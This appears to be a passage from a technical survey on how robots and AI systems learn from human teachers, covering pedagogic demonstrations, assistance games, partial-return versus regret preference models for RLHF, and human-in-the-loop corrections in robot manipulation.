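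The game took no points for extra steps, so these detours didn't lower anyone's score, and the two groups earned about the same. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would give up anything to teach. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed these demonstrations and added a task in which teaching could lose the player points. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the player over the next tile. In each round the jumpers were either strong, working three times in four, or weak, working one time in four. The 41 people in the showing group gained 50 points if a partner could tell whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and lost 50 if the partner couldn't.

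Jumping over a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one. A person who attempts the jump therefore probably believes the jumper is strong, and an observer can infer this even if the jump fails. Suppose people attempt the jump 60% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% with weak ones. An attempt is then six times as likely with a strong jumper, while a jump is three times as likely to fail with a weak one, so a failed attempt is still twice as likely with a strong jumper. An observer who only counted successes would instead conclude that the jumper is weak.

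People in the showing group seem to have counted on observers to reason about their intentions. They made 0.71 more jumps per round than the 39 people who were only playing, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. A model of a teacher whose pupil learns only from outcomes predicted the extra jumps but not the extra risks. The teaching model also fitted the people who were only playing better than a plain planning model did, but by a much smaller margin than in the showing group, so a better fit does not by itself prove that a particular person is teaching.

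### What the observers gained

*Showing versus Doing* gave people's demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not account for a demonstrator's intent to teach. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing how to do the task than from people who were only doing it.

Ho and colleagues then showed the recordings to human observers. For the coloured tiles, watching a demonstration meant to teach multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, so an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 86% of the time. For the jumper tiles, the factor was 2.3.

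The researchers also told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, whether or not this was true. A pedagogic learner needs this cue, but it made little difference. It raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14 for the coloured tiles and had no detectable effect for the jumpers. Ho and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement in the jumper task, which had only two possible answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from better demonstrations, which a literal learner can use too. The false cue also did not noticeably harm observers who watched people merely doing the task, so human observers may rely on the assumption of teaching less than the equations imply.

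Framing can matter more when the demonstration itself is ambiguous. Ho and colleagues discuss a study by Butler and Markman in which an adult tidying a table put a wooden block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. Four-year-olds who had first heard "Look, watch this" later tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks than children who saw the adult place the block deliberately but without addressing them. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. In Ho and colleagues' account, the movement looks like a slip in the tidying to an observer who takes it literally, but an observer who assumes the adult is teaching sees it as the point of the lesson.

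### A game in which only the person knows the reward

The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model wants the learner to believe the truth, but a person with a household robot usually wants a practical result, such as clean dishes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a person who wants only a good result still has reason to teach the robot.

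They describe a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both act in the same world and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_person, a_robot; θ)

where θ stands for what the person cares about. The person knows θ and the robot doesn't, though it has a prior belief about it and can watch what she does. Researchers now often call this kind of game an *assistance game*, because the robot's goal is to serve the person's preferences, not to copy them. If it notices that she wants coffee every morning, it should learn to make her coffee and not to want coffee itself. Neither player has an instruction to teach or to learn. The person gains by teaching because a better-informed robot will earn more for both of them.

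Their office-supplies example shows how this changes a demonstration. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

If the person were alone and valued paperclips even slightly more than staples, she would make two paperclips. A robot that expects this would conclude from two paperclips that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and would make 90 paperclips. If it saw one of each, it would conclude that she was indifferent and make 50 of each. Suppose that θ is really 0.52:

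| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. In general, making one of each is the better demonstration when 1 + 50 exceeds 2θ + 90θ, that is, when θ is below about 0.554. By symmetry, θ must also be above 0.446, so this range covers about 11% of the possible values. Outside it, the ordinary expert demonstration is also the best lesson. At θ = 0.8, for example, she has no reason to convey exactly how much she prefers paperclips, because the robot would make 90 of them anyway.

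Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. In an example with two areas of high reward, the expert demonstration taught the robot where the highest reward was but little else. A demonstration designed to teach the robot passed through both areas, and the robot then estimated the whole reward function more accurately. The researchers conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate.

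Real people may not be able to do this well, because to choose the best lesson, the person has to predict what the robot will infer from every possible demonstration. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that, in complicated robot tasks, people may find it easier to just perform well than to also consider how the robot learns. The best pair of strategies in the game also depends on the person and the robot having agreed in advance how to play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an actual robot would have to cope with not knowing the person's strategy.

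### The cost of misjudging the teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is only doing the task, or to mistake someone who is only doing the task for a teacher. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed.

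A literal walker has no preference, so she uses the grass half the time if it is allowed and always uses the pavement if it is forbidden. A literal robot that starts undecided and sees her on the pavement therefore gives "grass allowed" a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1), or 1/3. A pedagogic walker always crosses the grass when it is allowed, to make that clear. A pedagogic robot that sees someone on the pavement therefore gives "grass allowed" a probability of 0. If that person wasn't trying to teach, the grass may well be allowed, but the robot has ruled that out.

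To compare the costs, suppose that the penalty is the square of the difference between the robot's belief and the truth, with 1 for "allowed" and 0 for "forbidden". If the two rules are equally common, the average penalties are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic walker | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal walker | 0.167 | 0.25 |

The pedagogic robot has both the best result and the worst. Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U(H, R) the payoff when they meet. Then

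U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is at least as good as H₀ when the robot is R₀

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, because the second line only requires that her attempt to teach does no harm.

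The ranking makes the literal robot the safer choice for a designer who wants to limit the worst outcome. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach and on the size of the gains and losses. With the penalties above, the pedagogic robot does better only if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. Suppose instead that the robot can take a short cut over the grass, worth 6 points if that is allowed and −2 if it isn't. After seeing someone use the pavement, the literal robot still believes there is a 1/3 chance that walking on the grass is allowed, so it takes the short cut and averages 2 points with either kind of person. The pedagogic robot averages 3 with a pedagogic person and 1.5 with a literal one, so it does better if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

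### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then used the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*, for which 60 people had signed up. Their robots had to identify which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The literal robot assumed that players were Boltzmann-rational. The pedagogic robot assumed that players received the game's points plus a bonus whenever a step raised the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The models used settings that earlier work had chosen to match the same people's behaviour.

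As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot unexpectedly scored slightly higher than the pedagogic robot, which was built for that situation. This difference was not statistically significant, so the fair conclusion is that the pedagogic robot had no advantage there.

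When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. The problem was therefore that real teachers departed from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were behaving literally at least part of the time. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who were teaching.

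They checked how much this would matter by simulating mixed behaviour. When only 70% of simulated teachers were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated teachers who switched between the two kinds of behaviour from step to step. When every teacher was pedagogic on half their steps, the best estimate for the group as a whole, the pedagogic robot still reached 97%. When each simulated teacher had the proportion estimated for one real participant, accuracy fell to 90%, so the variation between people lowered accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

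This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot outperformed the literal one in the simulations, but it did not with real teachers. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot was more robust to them.

Two features of the experiment may explain why the demonstrations didn't fit the pedagogic model. The participants believed that another person would watch them, so they had no reason to tailor their steps to the learning algorithm. They also never saw what anyone had learned from them, so they couldn't discover that a loop was confusing or a detour unnecessary. A teacher who could see the robot's guesses might move closer to the pedagogic model, or might teach in some other way that the model doesn't include. One small task with movement on coloured tiles can't show how often pedagogic interpretation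 would fail elsewhere.

### Why a better model of behaviour can make worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it the more accurate model, in which people switch between literal and pedagogic steps. This model predicted the teachers' moves far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic one, but the robot that used it was no better at working out the rewards.

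They explain how this can happen with an abstract example, which is easier to follow as a version of the walk. Suppose the walker can also go round by the road, and a robot has records of nine walks. On three of them the grass was allowed, and she crossed it twice and took the pavement once. On the other six it was forbidden, and she took the pavement twice and the road four times. Two models agree about what she does when the grass is allowed but differ about what she does when it is forbidden:

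| | Pavement, if grass is forbidden | Road, if grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the records exactly and makes the nine walks four times as probable as model B does. But the robot needs to work out the rule from the walk, and model B is better for that. A walk on the grass or the road settles the rule under either model, so only the three pavement walks are in doubt. If the robot starts out undecided, model A leaves it at 50% after each of these, so the three correct answers have a combined probability of 1/8, or 0.125. Model B puts 1/3 on "allowed" and 2/3 on "forbidden", so the combined probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148.

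In this example, model B benefits from a second mistake, the robot's assumption that the two rules were equally common, when the grass was forbidden on two thirds of the walks. With the right proportions, model A would also have reached 0.148. This mistake can't explain the problem with the coloured tiles, because every participant demonstrated all eight reward functions and the robots rightly treated them as equally likely. A model can also gain accuracy by predicting habits that have nothing to do with the rewards, such as how long people dawdle before finishing, while misjudging the few steps that distinguish a safe colour from a dangerous one.

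A designer should therefore choose a model of the teacher by how well it recovers known rewards from new people's demonstrations. Measuring this requires an experiment in which researchers tell participants what to value, as Ho and colleagues did. Recordings of people pursuing their own goals can test a model's predictions of behaviour but not its inferences about rewards, because the true rewards are unknown.

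### Inferring whether someone is teaching

Milli and Dragan's robots assumed a particular kind of teacher from the start. A learner can instead estimate both what the teacher wants and how she makes her choices. The mushroom study by Sumers and colleagues was partly a response to the problem of fixing assumptions about the teacher in advance, and its most successful listener inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

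That result is encouraging, but speakers who choose from a menu have few ways to depart from the model. A person moving freely around a grid can loop, swerve or dawdle for reasons nobody has modelled. Ho and colleagues found that a model of an observer who is unsure of the demonstrator's intentions could estimate from her movements whether she was trying to inform. In both of their tasks, it gave a higher probability of teaching to people in the showing group. A robot could use such an estimate to decide when to try a pedagogic interpretation, though Milli and Dragan's results suggest that it would also need to know how the person teaches.

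Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that people find easier to teach. A simple literal learner may be easier to teach because people can better predict what it will conclude. The evidence so far supports asking people to show the task and then interpreting what they do literally. The literal algorithm in *Showing versus Doing* learned more from people who knew they were teaching, without having to estimate how pedagogic each person was.

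This advice applies to learners that infer a reward function. Many robots instead copy the demonstrated movements, and a demonstration meant to teach can mislead them. Gärdenfors describes how people demonstrating a task slow some actions down and exaggerate them, and with children also pause before and after the task. A robot that copied all this would learn to pause and exaggerate, and on the coloured tiles it would learn to pace back and forth between orange and blue. Unless the software can distinguish the actions the task requires from those added for emphasis, the designer of a copying robot should ask people to do the task as they would if nobody were watching.

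## Asking people to compare two behaviours

People who can't land a spacecraft or explain how to do it can still watch two recorded landings and say which is better. To learn from that choice, a program needs a *preference model*, an assumed formula that links the person's hidden reward function to the choice. The Boltzmann formula is only part of such a model. If the options are short clips from a longer task, the designer still has to decide what counts as a clip's reward. It could be only what the learner earned during the clip, or it could also include how good the learner's position is when the clip ends.

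### From choices to a reward function

The program starts with a guess at the reward function. It uses the preference model to calculate how probable each recorded choice would be if the guess were right, then adjusts the guess to make the choices more probable. In practice it minimises

loss = −Σ log P(chosen clip over rejected clip)

where the sum runs over all the pairs that people compared. A choice to which the current guess gives a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gives 10% adds 2.30, so the program gains most by correcting guesses that make real choices look unlikely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options. Nothing in the procedure checks whether people really choose as P assumes.

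### A coin, a goal and two clips

Suppose a vehicle drives around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point and can be collected only once, and reaching the goal adds 50 points and ends the task. The vehicle starts four steps from the goal. In clip A it drives three steps away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B it drives three steps towards the goal and collects nothing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair to show how two preference models can disagree.

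The *partial return* of a clip is the sum of the rewards within it. Its *regret* is how much the vehicle has given up compared with the best possible driving:

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

V\* is the most that the vehicle could still earn from a given position.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| V\* at the start (four steps from the goal) | 50 − 4 = 46 | 46 |
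| V\* at the end | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Regret | 46 − (−1 + 43) = 4 | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 |

Both models use the Boltzmann formula, here with β = 1. If a clip's reward is its partial return, the probability of choosing A is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 88%. If the reward is minus the regret, the probability is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁰), or 2%.

A program can learn the wrong reward function if its designer assumes the wrong model of how people choose. Suppose that people choose by regret, so 98% of them pick clip B, but the designer assumes they choose by partial return. Suppose also that the reward function has only three numbers, one each for a move, a coin and the goal. Both clips contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so their partial returns differ only by the two coins. The program can then match people's choices only by giving each coin a value of −2. An agent trained with this reward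 function would drive around coins that people wanted it to collect.

### What unlimited choices could reveal

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model and asked what a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons. If a person chooses by regret, any reward function that reproduces all their choices must have the same best policies as their own reward function. This is because a clip made up entirely of best actions has zero regret and every other clip has more, so a complete set of comparisons puts the best actions at the top.

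Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose the program adds 2 to the reward for every move. Every three-move clip gains 6, so the differences between clips stay the same and the new reward function fits the choices as well as the old one. But each move now has a reward of 1 instead of -1, so the agent gets the most reward by driving around forever. Designers can reduce this problem by including pairs in which one clip reaches the end of the task early and gets no reward afterwards, because the two clips then gain different amounts. Knox and colleagues found that the partial return model did extremely badly without such a remedy in grid tasks that end at a goal.

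Chance causes a different problem. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble loses 10 half the time and wins some other amount the rest of the time. If the win pays 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better action. If it pays 9, the gamble is worth −0.5. Someone who always chooses the higher partial return will prefer a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, in both cases. Her choices can't show whether to gamble. (Occasional mistakes would help, because their frequency shows how large the differences are.)

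When chance plays a part, people following the regret model compare the average value of the chosen action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect their judgement. They would prefer a losing gamble to playing safe if a win would have paid 11, but would prefer playing safe to a winning gamble if the win paid 9. Judging this way is harder because they have to recognise a good decision regardless of its outcome. Knox and colleagues accept that people will do this less well in unfamiliar tasks.

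### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on online workers, using a delivery game much like the example. The workers learned the rules by playing, then compared pairs of short routes. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and reward functions fitted using the regret model tended to produce better policies.

In the control groups of the later study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the researchers just asked people which path they preferred. People chose the path with the lower regret 68.8% of the time in one group and 69.9% in another. They chose the path with the higher partial return only 53.7% and 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. Regret clearly describes their preferences better, though it still fails to match about three choices in ten.

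These results fit the dog experiments, in which many people praised a step because it led towards the house. However, the game may favour regret. The participants knew how many points everything was worth and had practised getting the highest score, so they had good reason to think about the goal when they watched a clip. People comparing clips of an unfamiliar robot may not look as far ahead.

Partial return is still the usual choice. For example, when Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in simulations, the artificial teacher chose between clips by their summed rewards, and a regret-based version appears only in an appendix. Regret is less common partly because it takes more computation. Calculating it requires finding the best possible behaviour under the current estimate of the reward function, and that estimate changes at every step of the fitting. Researchers have approximated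 this in small grids, but it is much harder for a language model.

### When a program mistakes regret for reward

If partial return describes people so poorly, it is surprising that algorithms based on it work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Suppose people choose by regret, the program assumes partial return, and its reward function can give a separate score to every step in every position. The scores it learns then approximate the *optimal advantage*, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. (The advantage in COACH compares an action with the learner's current behaviour instead.)

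In the coin example, a step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0. A step away has −2, because the vehicle has to make the move and later undo it, and a step away onto a coin has −1. The three steps of clip A add up to −4, the negative of its regret. An agent that treats these scores as rewards will behave correctly, because the best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less. It will also learn faster than from the true rewards, because each score immediately shows whether the step was right.

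That holds only for exact scores. Choices between clips of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the fitted function may be, say, 1.5 too high everywhere. A step towards the goal then scores 1.5 and a step back −0.5, so the vehicle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. This is the same kind of positive reward cycle that kept the dog out of the house, but it arises here without praise. Conversely, if every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the task as soon as it can, even when it should carry on.

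Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated choices. They compared agents that added up the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each position. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. The mistake is therefore often harmless. A designer who suspects that people choose by regret can still avoid the risk by having the agent take the highest-scoring action, which stays the same if all the scores are 1.5 too high.

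### Changing the answers instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the preference model and changed how people answered, so that their choices would fit it better. In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and did not steer a control group. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

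| What the researchers changed | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantities during the choice | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

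They also fitted reward functions to each group's choices and trained policies on those functions. A policy counted as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves.

Some participants saw each path's score beside it, and others saw its regret, which the researchers called "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers, but both groups' choices shifted strongly towards the model based on the number they saw. Their choices also generally produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did.

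The groups judged different mixes of clips, which makes the improvement in the policies harder to interpret. Pairs chosen to include a path that ended early made up about 21% of the control group's data, but 46% of the data from people who saw scores and 41% from people who saw opportunity costs. The partial return model needs such pairs to determine the level of the rewards, so the mix of clips may account for some of its improvement. A designer also can't show people scores or opportunity costs without already knowing the reward function.

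Training people is a method that a designer could use with real teachers. Participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the vehicle could still earn. The second number ranks two paths from the same starting point exactly as regret does. Participants then practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback on whether they had applied the rule correctly. All groups then judged the same 500 pairs, with each person judging 50.

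Both groups followed their rule about three quarters of the time. The final question named the quantity they had learned, so this result reflects both the lesson and an explicit instruction. The choices of people trained to use regret led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did. Training in partial return had the opposite effect. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few pairs in which one path reached the goal early. When they added 50 such pairs with simulated answers, the partial return model produced better policies from every group's data. Getting people to follow a model therefore isn't enough if the clips lack the information the model requires.

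Teachers will usually have to apply their training to a task whose rewards nobody has written down. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game then judged a spaceship's route in a new game with different point values. People trained in partial return still followed that rule more closely than the control group did, but people trained in regret did not follow the regret rule any more closely than the control group.

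Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame mental fatigue. On seven-point scales, the people trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and were less confident that they could work out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. The control group's high agreement with regret may matter as much. It was already 72.9%, and even training in the same game had raised agreement to only 75.4%. The choices of people trained in regret still produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did, though with ten people per group, that could be chance.

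**Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's answers modestly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no detectable difference to how well regret fitted their answers. Both new questions led to near-optimal policies more often than the control question. In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the decision-making question lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that could be chance. Rewording a question takes little effort, but its effect is hard to predict, so a designer has to test it.

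The evidence for training and rewording is weaker than it looks from the p-values, because the statistical tests treated each choice as independent, although hundreds of choices came from nine or ten people, each with their own habits. The researchers also excluded people who failed checks of attention and understanding: 19 of 49 in the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment. The results therefore come from people who understood the game, and a company that hires raters may not be able to reject such a large share of them.

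### Whether this steers people too far

A reasonable objection is that these methods train people to say what suits the algorithm. The researchers told participants in the partial return group not to count the van's chances of scoring more later as a reason to choose a path, though many people would consider that a good reason. On average, that group rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the group trained in regret.

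Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't change the person's reward function, only how she uses it to answer. Someone who cares about deliveries and coins as much as before can still give different answers to "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which path has the highest score so far?" Given which question she answered, the program can interpret either answer correctly. It may even be worth combining the two kinds of answer, since choices by outcome show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and choices by regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

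The reply works for the experiments, where the researchers set the reward function themselves by assigning points and so could check that the program had recovered the right values. It is weaker when people bring their own values, because nobody can check whether a lesson in ignoring the future has changed what they care about or only how they answer. It also depends on people having a settled reward function behind their answers, which is doubtful for raters of language model answers. Steering people towards regret is easier to defend, since they mostly agree with that rule and already lean towards it. Whichever rule a designer teaches, the exact question should be stored with the data. If another team later uses a regret model to analyse choices about the "score so far", it will make the reverse of the mistake with the coins.

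### Single answers and long tasks

The dispute makes no difference when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and the exchange ends there. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, but the rater judges the whole, so the answer counts as a single action. Nothing follows it, so the value of the end position is zero and the regret is

regret(answer) = V\*(prompt) − R(answer)

Both answers start from the same prompt, so V\*(prompt) cancels. If the best possible answer is worth 10 and the two being compared are worth 7 and 5, their regrets are 3 and 5. The difference is 2 under either model, so both models predict that 88% of raters will choose the better answer.

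A conversation with several turns is more complicated, because a reply can affect what happens next. Developers have often ignored this and trained the model as if each reply were the last. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that many RLHF methods still treat prompts as independent. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, which an agent should add up over the whole conversation. But if raters judge by regret, their scores already account for where each reply leads, so choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right policy. The code is the same under both interpretations.

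The interpretation matters again when a designer wants the agent to plan over many turns. Suppose raters give an assistant a high score for asking for a missing date before booking a table, because the question leads to a better booking. If the agent receives that score as a reward each time it asks, it may learn to keep asking questions and never book anything.

The same problem arises with clips from long agent tasks. A rater might compare two recordings of the first ten minutes of a programming job. One agent has made three tests pass with quick fixes it will have to undo, while the other has found the cause of the fault but has not yet changed any code. A rater who goes by results so far will prefer the quick fixes, and one who thinks about the rest of the job will prefer the diagnosis. If chance plays no part, the two models again predict the same preference when raters see complete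 runs from the same starting point, but raters may then have to watch for hours. With short clips, the designer has to decide whether raters should judge the results so far or the prospects for the whole job, and fit the reward function accordingly.

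## Letting people step in while the agent acts

Someone who watches the agent act can take the controls when it goes wrong, correct it and hand control back, whereas a rater who compares two recordings can only judge them afterwards. Baraka and colleagues point out that corrections can be more efficient than full demonstrations for small adjustments, but that the teacher has to identify the error accurately.

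Corrections also cover situations that demonstrations miss. An expert who inserts a memory card into a computer rarely jams it at an angle, so her demonstrations don't show how to free a jammed card. A robot that copies her will eventually jam one. If she takes over at that moment, she shows it how to recover from a mistake it actually makes.

### One loop, step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL. The operator first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves it in three dimensions. In about five minutes, she collects roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which the researchers use to train a program that recognises success. She also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Then the loop begins:

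1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy and earns a reward only if the program recognises success.
2. The operator watches. If the robot gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from, she takes over for a while and then lets go.
3. The system saves every step in a general store. It also copies her steps into a second store, which holds the demonstrations.
4. A learning program draws half of each training batch from each store, updates the action values and the policy, and sends the new policy to the robot.

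Drawing equally from both stores gives the operator's actions extra weight. If the second store holds 3,000 steps and the general store 27,000, the learning program uses each of her corrections ten times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

HIL-SERL does not use the absence of an intervention as feedback. An uncorrected step gains value only if success tends to follow it. A successor, *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), treats each intervention as negative feedback on the actions that preceded it. It lowers the estimated values of up to ten robot actions immediately before the intervention, relative to an action learned from successful human behaviour. The robot acts ten times a second, so this covers at most one second. If the operator hesitates for three seconds before taking over, the original mistake falls outside the window, and the method penalises whatever the robot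 did while she was deciding.

Long rescues can also make the robot overvalue the mistakes that led to them. Suppose the robot jams the card, and the operator frees it and finishes the job in 20 steps. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.99, the jamming action is worth 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, to a robot that can repeat the operator's rescue exactly. Early in training the robot can't, so this value is far too high. The HIL-SERL paper therefore advises against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success. It reports that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

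### Hours of training and success rates

The table gives some of HIL-SERL's results, each from 100 trials after training. The comparison method, HG-DAgger, had the same number of attempts and a similar number of interventions, but it trained the robot to copy the operator rather than to learn from rewards.

| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
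| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 100% | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |

The operator supervises throughout, so the training time is a fair estimate of how long she spends, excluding preparation. Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no interventions, the robot never managed to fit the dashboard, and it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials. By the end of training with interventions, the operator no longer needed to step in.

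HIL-SERL performed worse when another group used it as a baseline. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 81% on five tasks, with the operator controlling 34.3% of all training steps. HIL-SERL succeeded in 85% of 20 trials at inserting a memory card. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, reports 83.67% success and 54.03% human control on a partly different set of tasks. Both teams were promoting their own alternatives, and their robots, tasks and training budgets differed from the original ones. The lower figures therefore don't refute the original results, but they do suggest that a buyer shouldn't expect 100% success from a new installation.

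The alternatives automate much of the rescuing. UniIntervene estimates how close the robot is to success and starts a recovery movement if progress stalls over several steps. A low estimate alone doesn't trigger the movement, because the estimate can dip briefly while the robot aligns a part. UniIntervene succeeded 88% of the time, with 14.6% human control. UniIntervene++ learns when to leave the policy alone, when to steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration and when to run a preprogrammed sequence of movements. It also withholds automated help at intervals to test what the policy can do by itself. It succeeded 89.67% of the time, with the operator steering for 0.77% of the steps. ReF-HIL kept the human corrections and reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task, and between 91.7% and 100% by the end.

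The 0.77% includes only the time the operator spent steering, not the time she had to watch. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety measure, so someone still has to be ready to step in, and automating the rescues may leave that person waiting almost all the time.

### Pushes as evidence about the goal

A person standing beside a robot can also correct it by pushing its arm. Most controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. If the robot is carrying a cup too high, the person has to keep pushing the arm down. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that an intentional push is evidence that the plan is wrong.

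In their model, the person's reward function is a weighted sum of features of the path, such as the cup's height, minus a penalty for the effort of pushing. The robot doesn't know the weights θ. It works out what path the push was meant to produce, compares that path's features Φ with those of its own plan, and adjusts its estimate:

θ ← θ + α × [Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path)]

It then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights, so the cup stays low after the person lets go.

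People rarely change only the feature they care about. Suppose both weights start at 0 and α is 1. A person pushes the cup down, which raises the "close to the table" feature by 0.4, but also pulls it slightly towards herself, which raises "close to the person" by 0.2. A robot that updates both weights will also try to come closer to her. Losey and colleagues tested a version that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In simulations with a clumsy teacher, the teacher had to correct this version on an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 for the version that updated every weight.

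In their first experiment with people, ten participants with technical backgrounds corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it returned to its plan, and its paths were closer to the ones the experimenters had asked for. They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7 when it learned, against 1.7 when it didn't. They didn't find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that a hard push sometimes seemed to put it into "another mode".

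A second experiment tested the one-feature rule with people. When they had to correct both the cup's angle and its height, the rule brought the learned weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, updating all the features gave a more accurate result for height, but the one-feature rule kept the cup's angle more accurate. Limiting the update reduces unintended changes but can slow learning of the correction the person meant to make.

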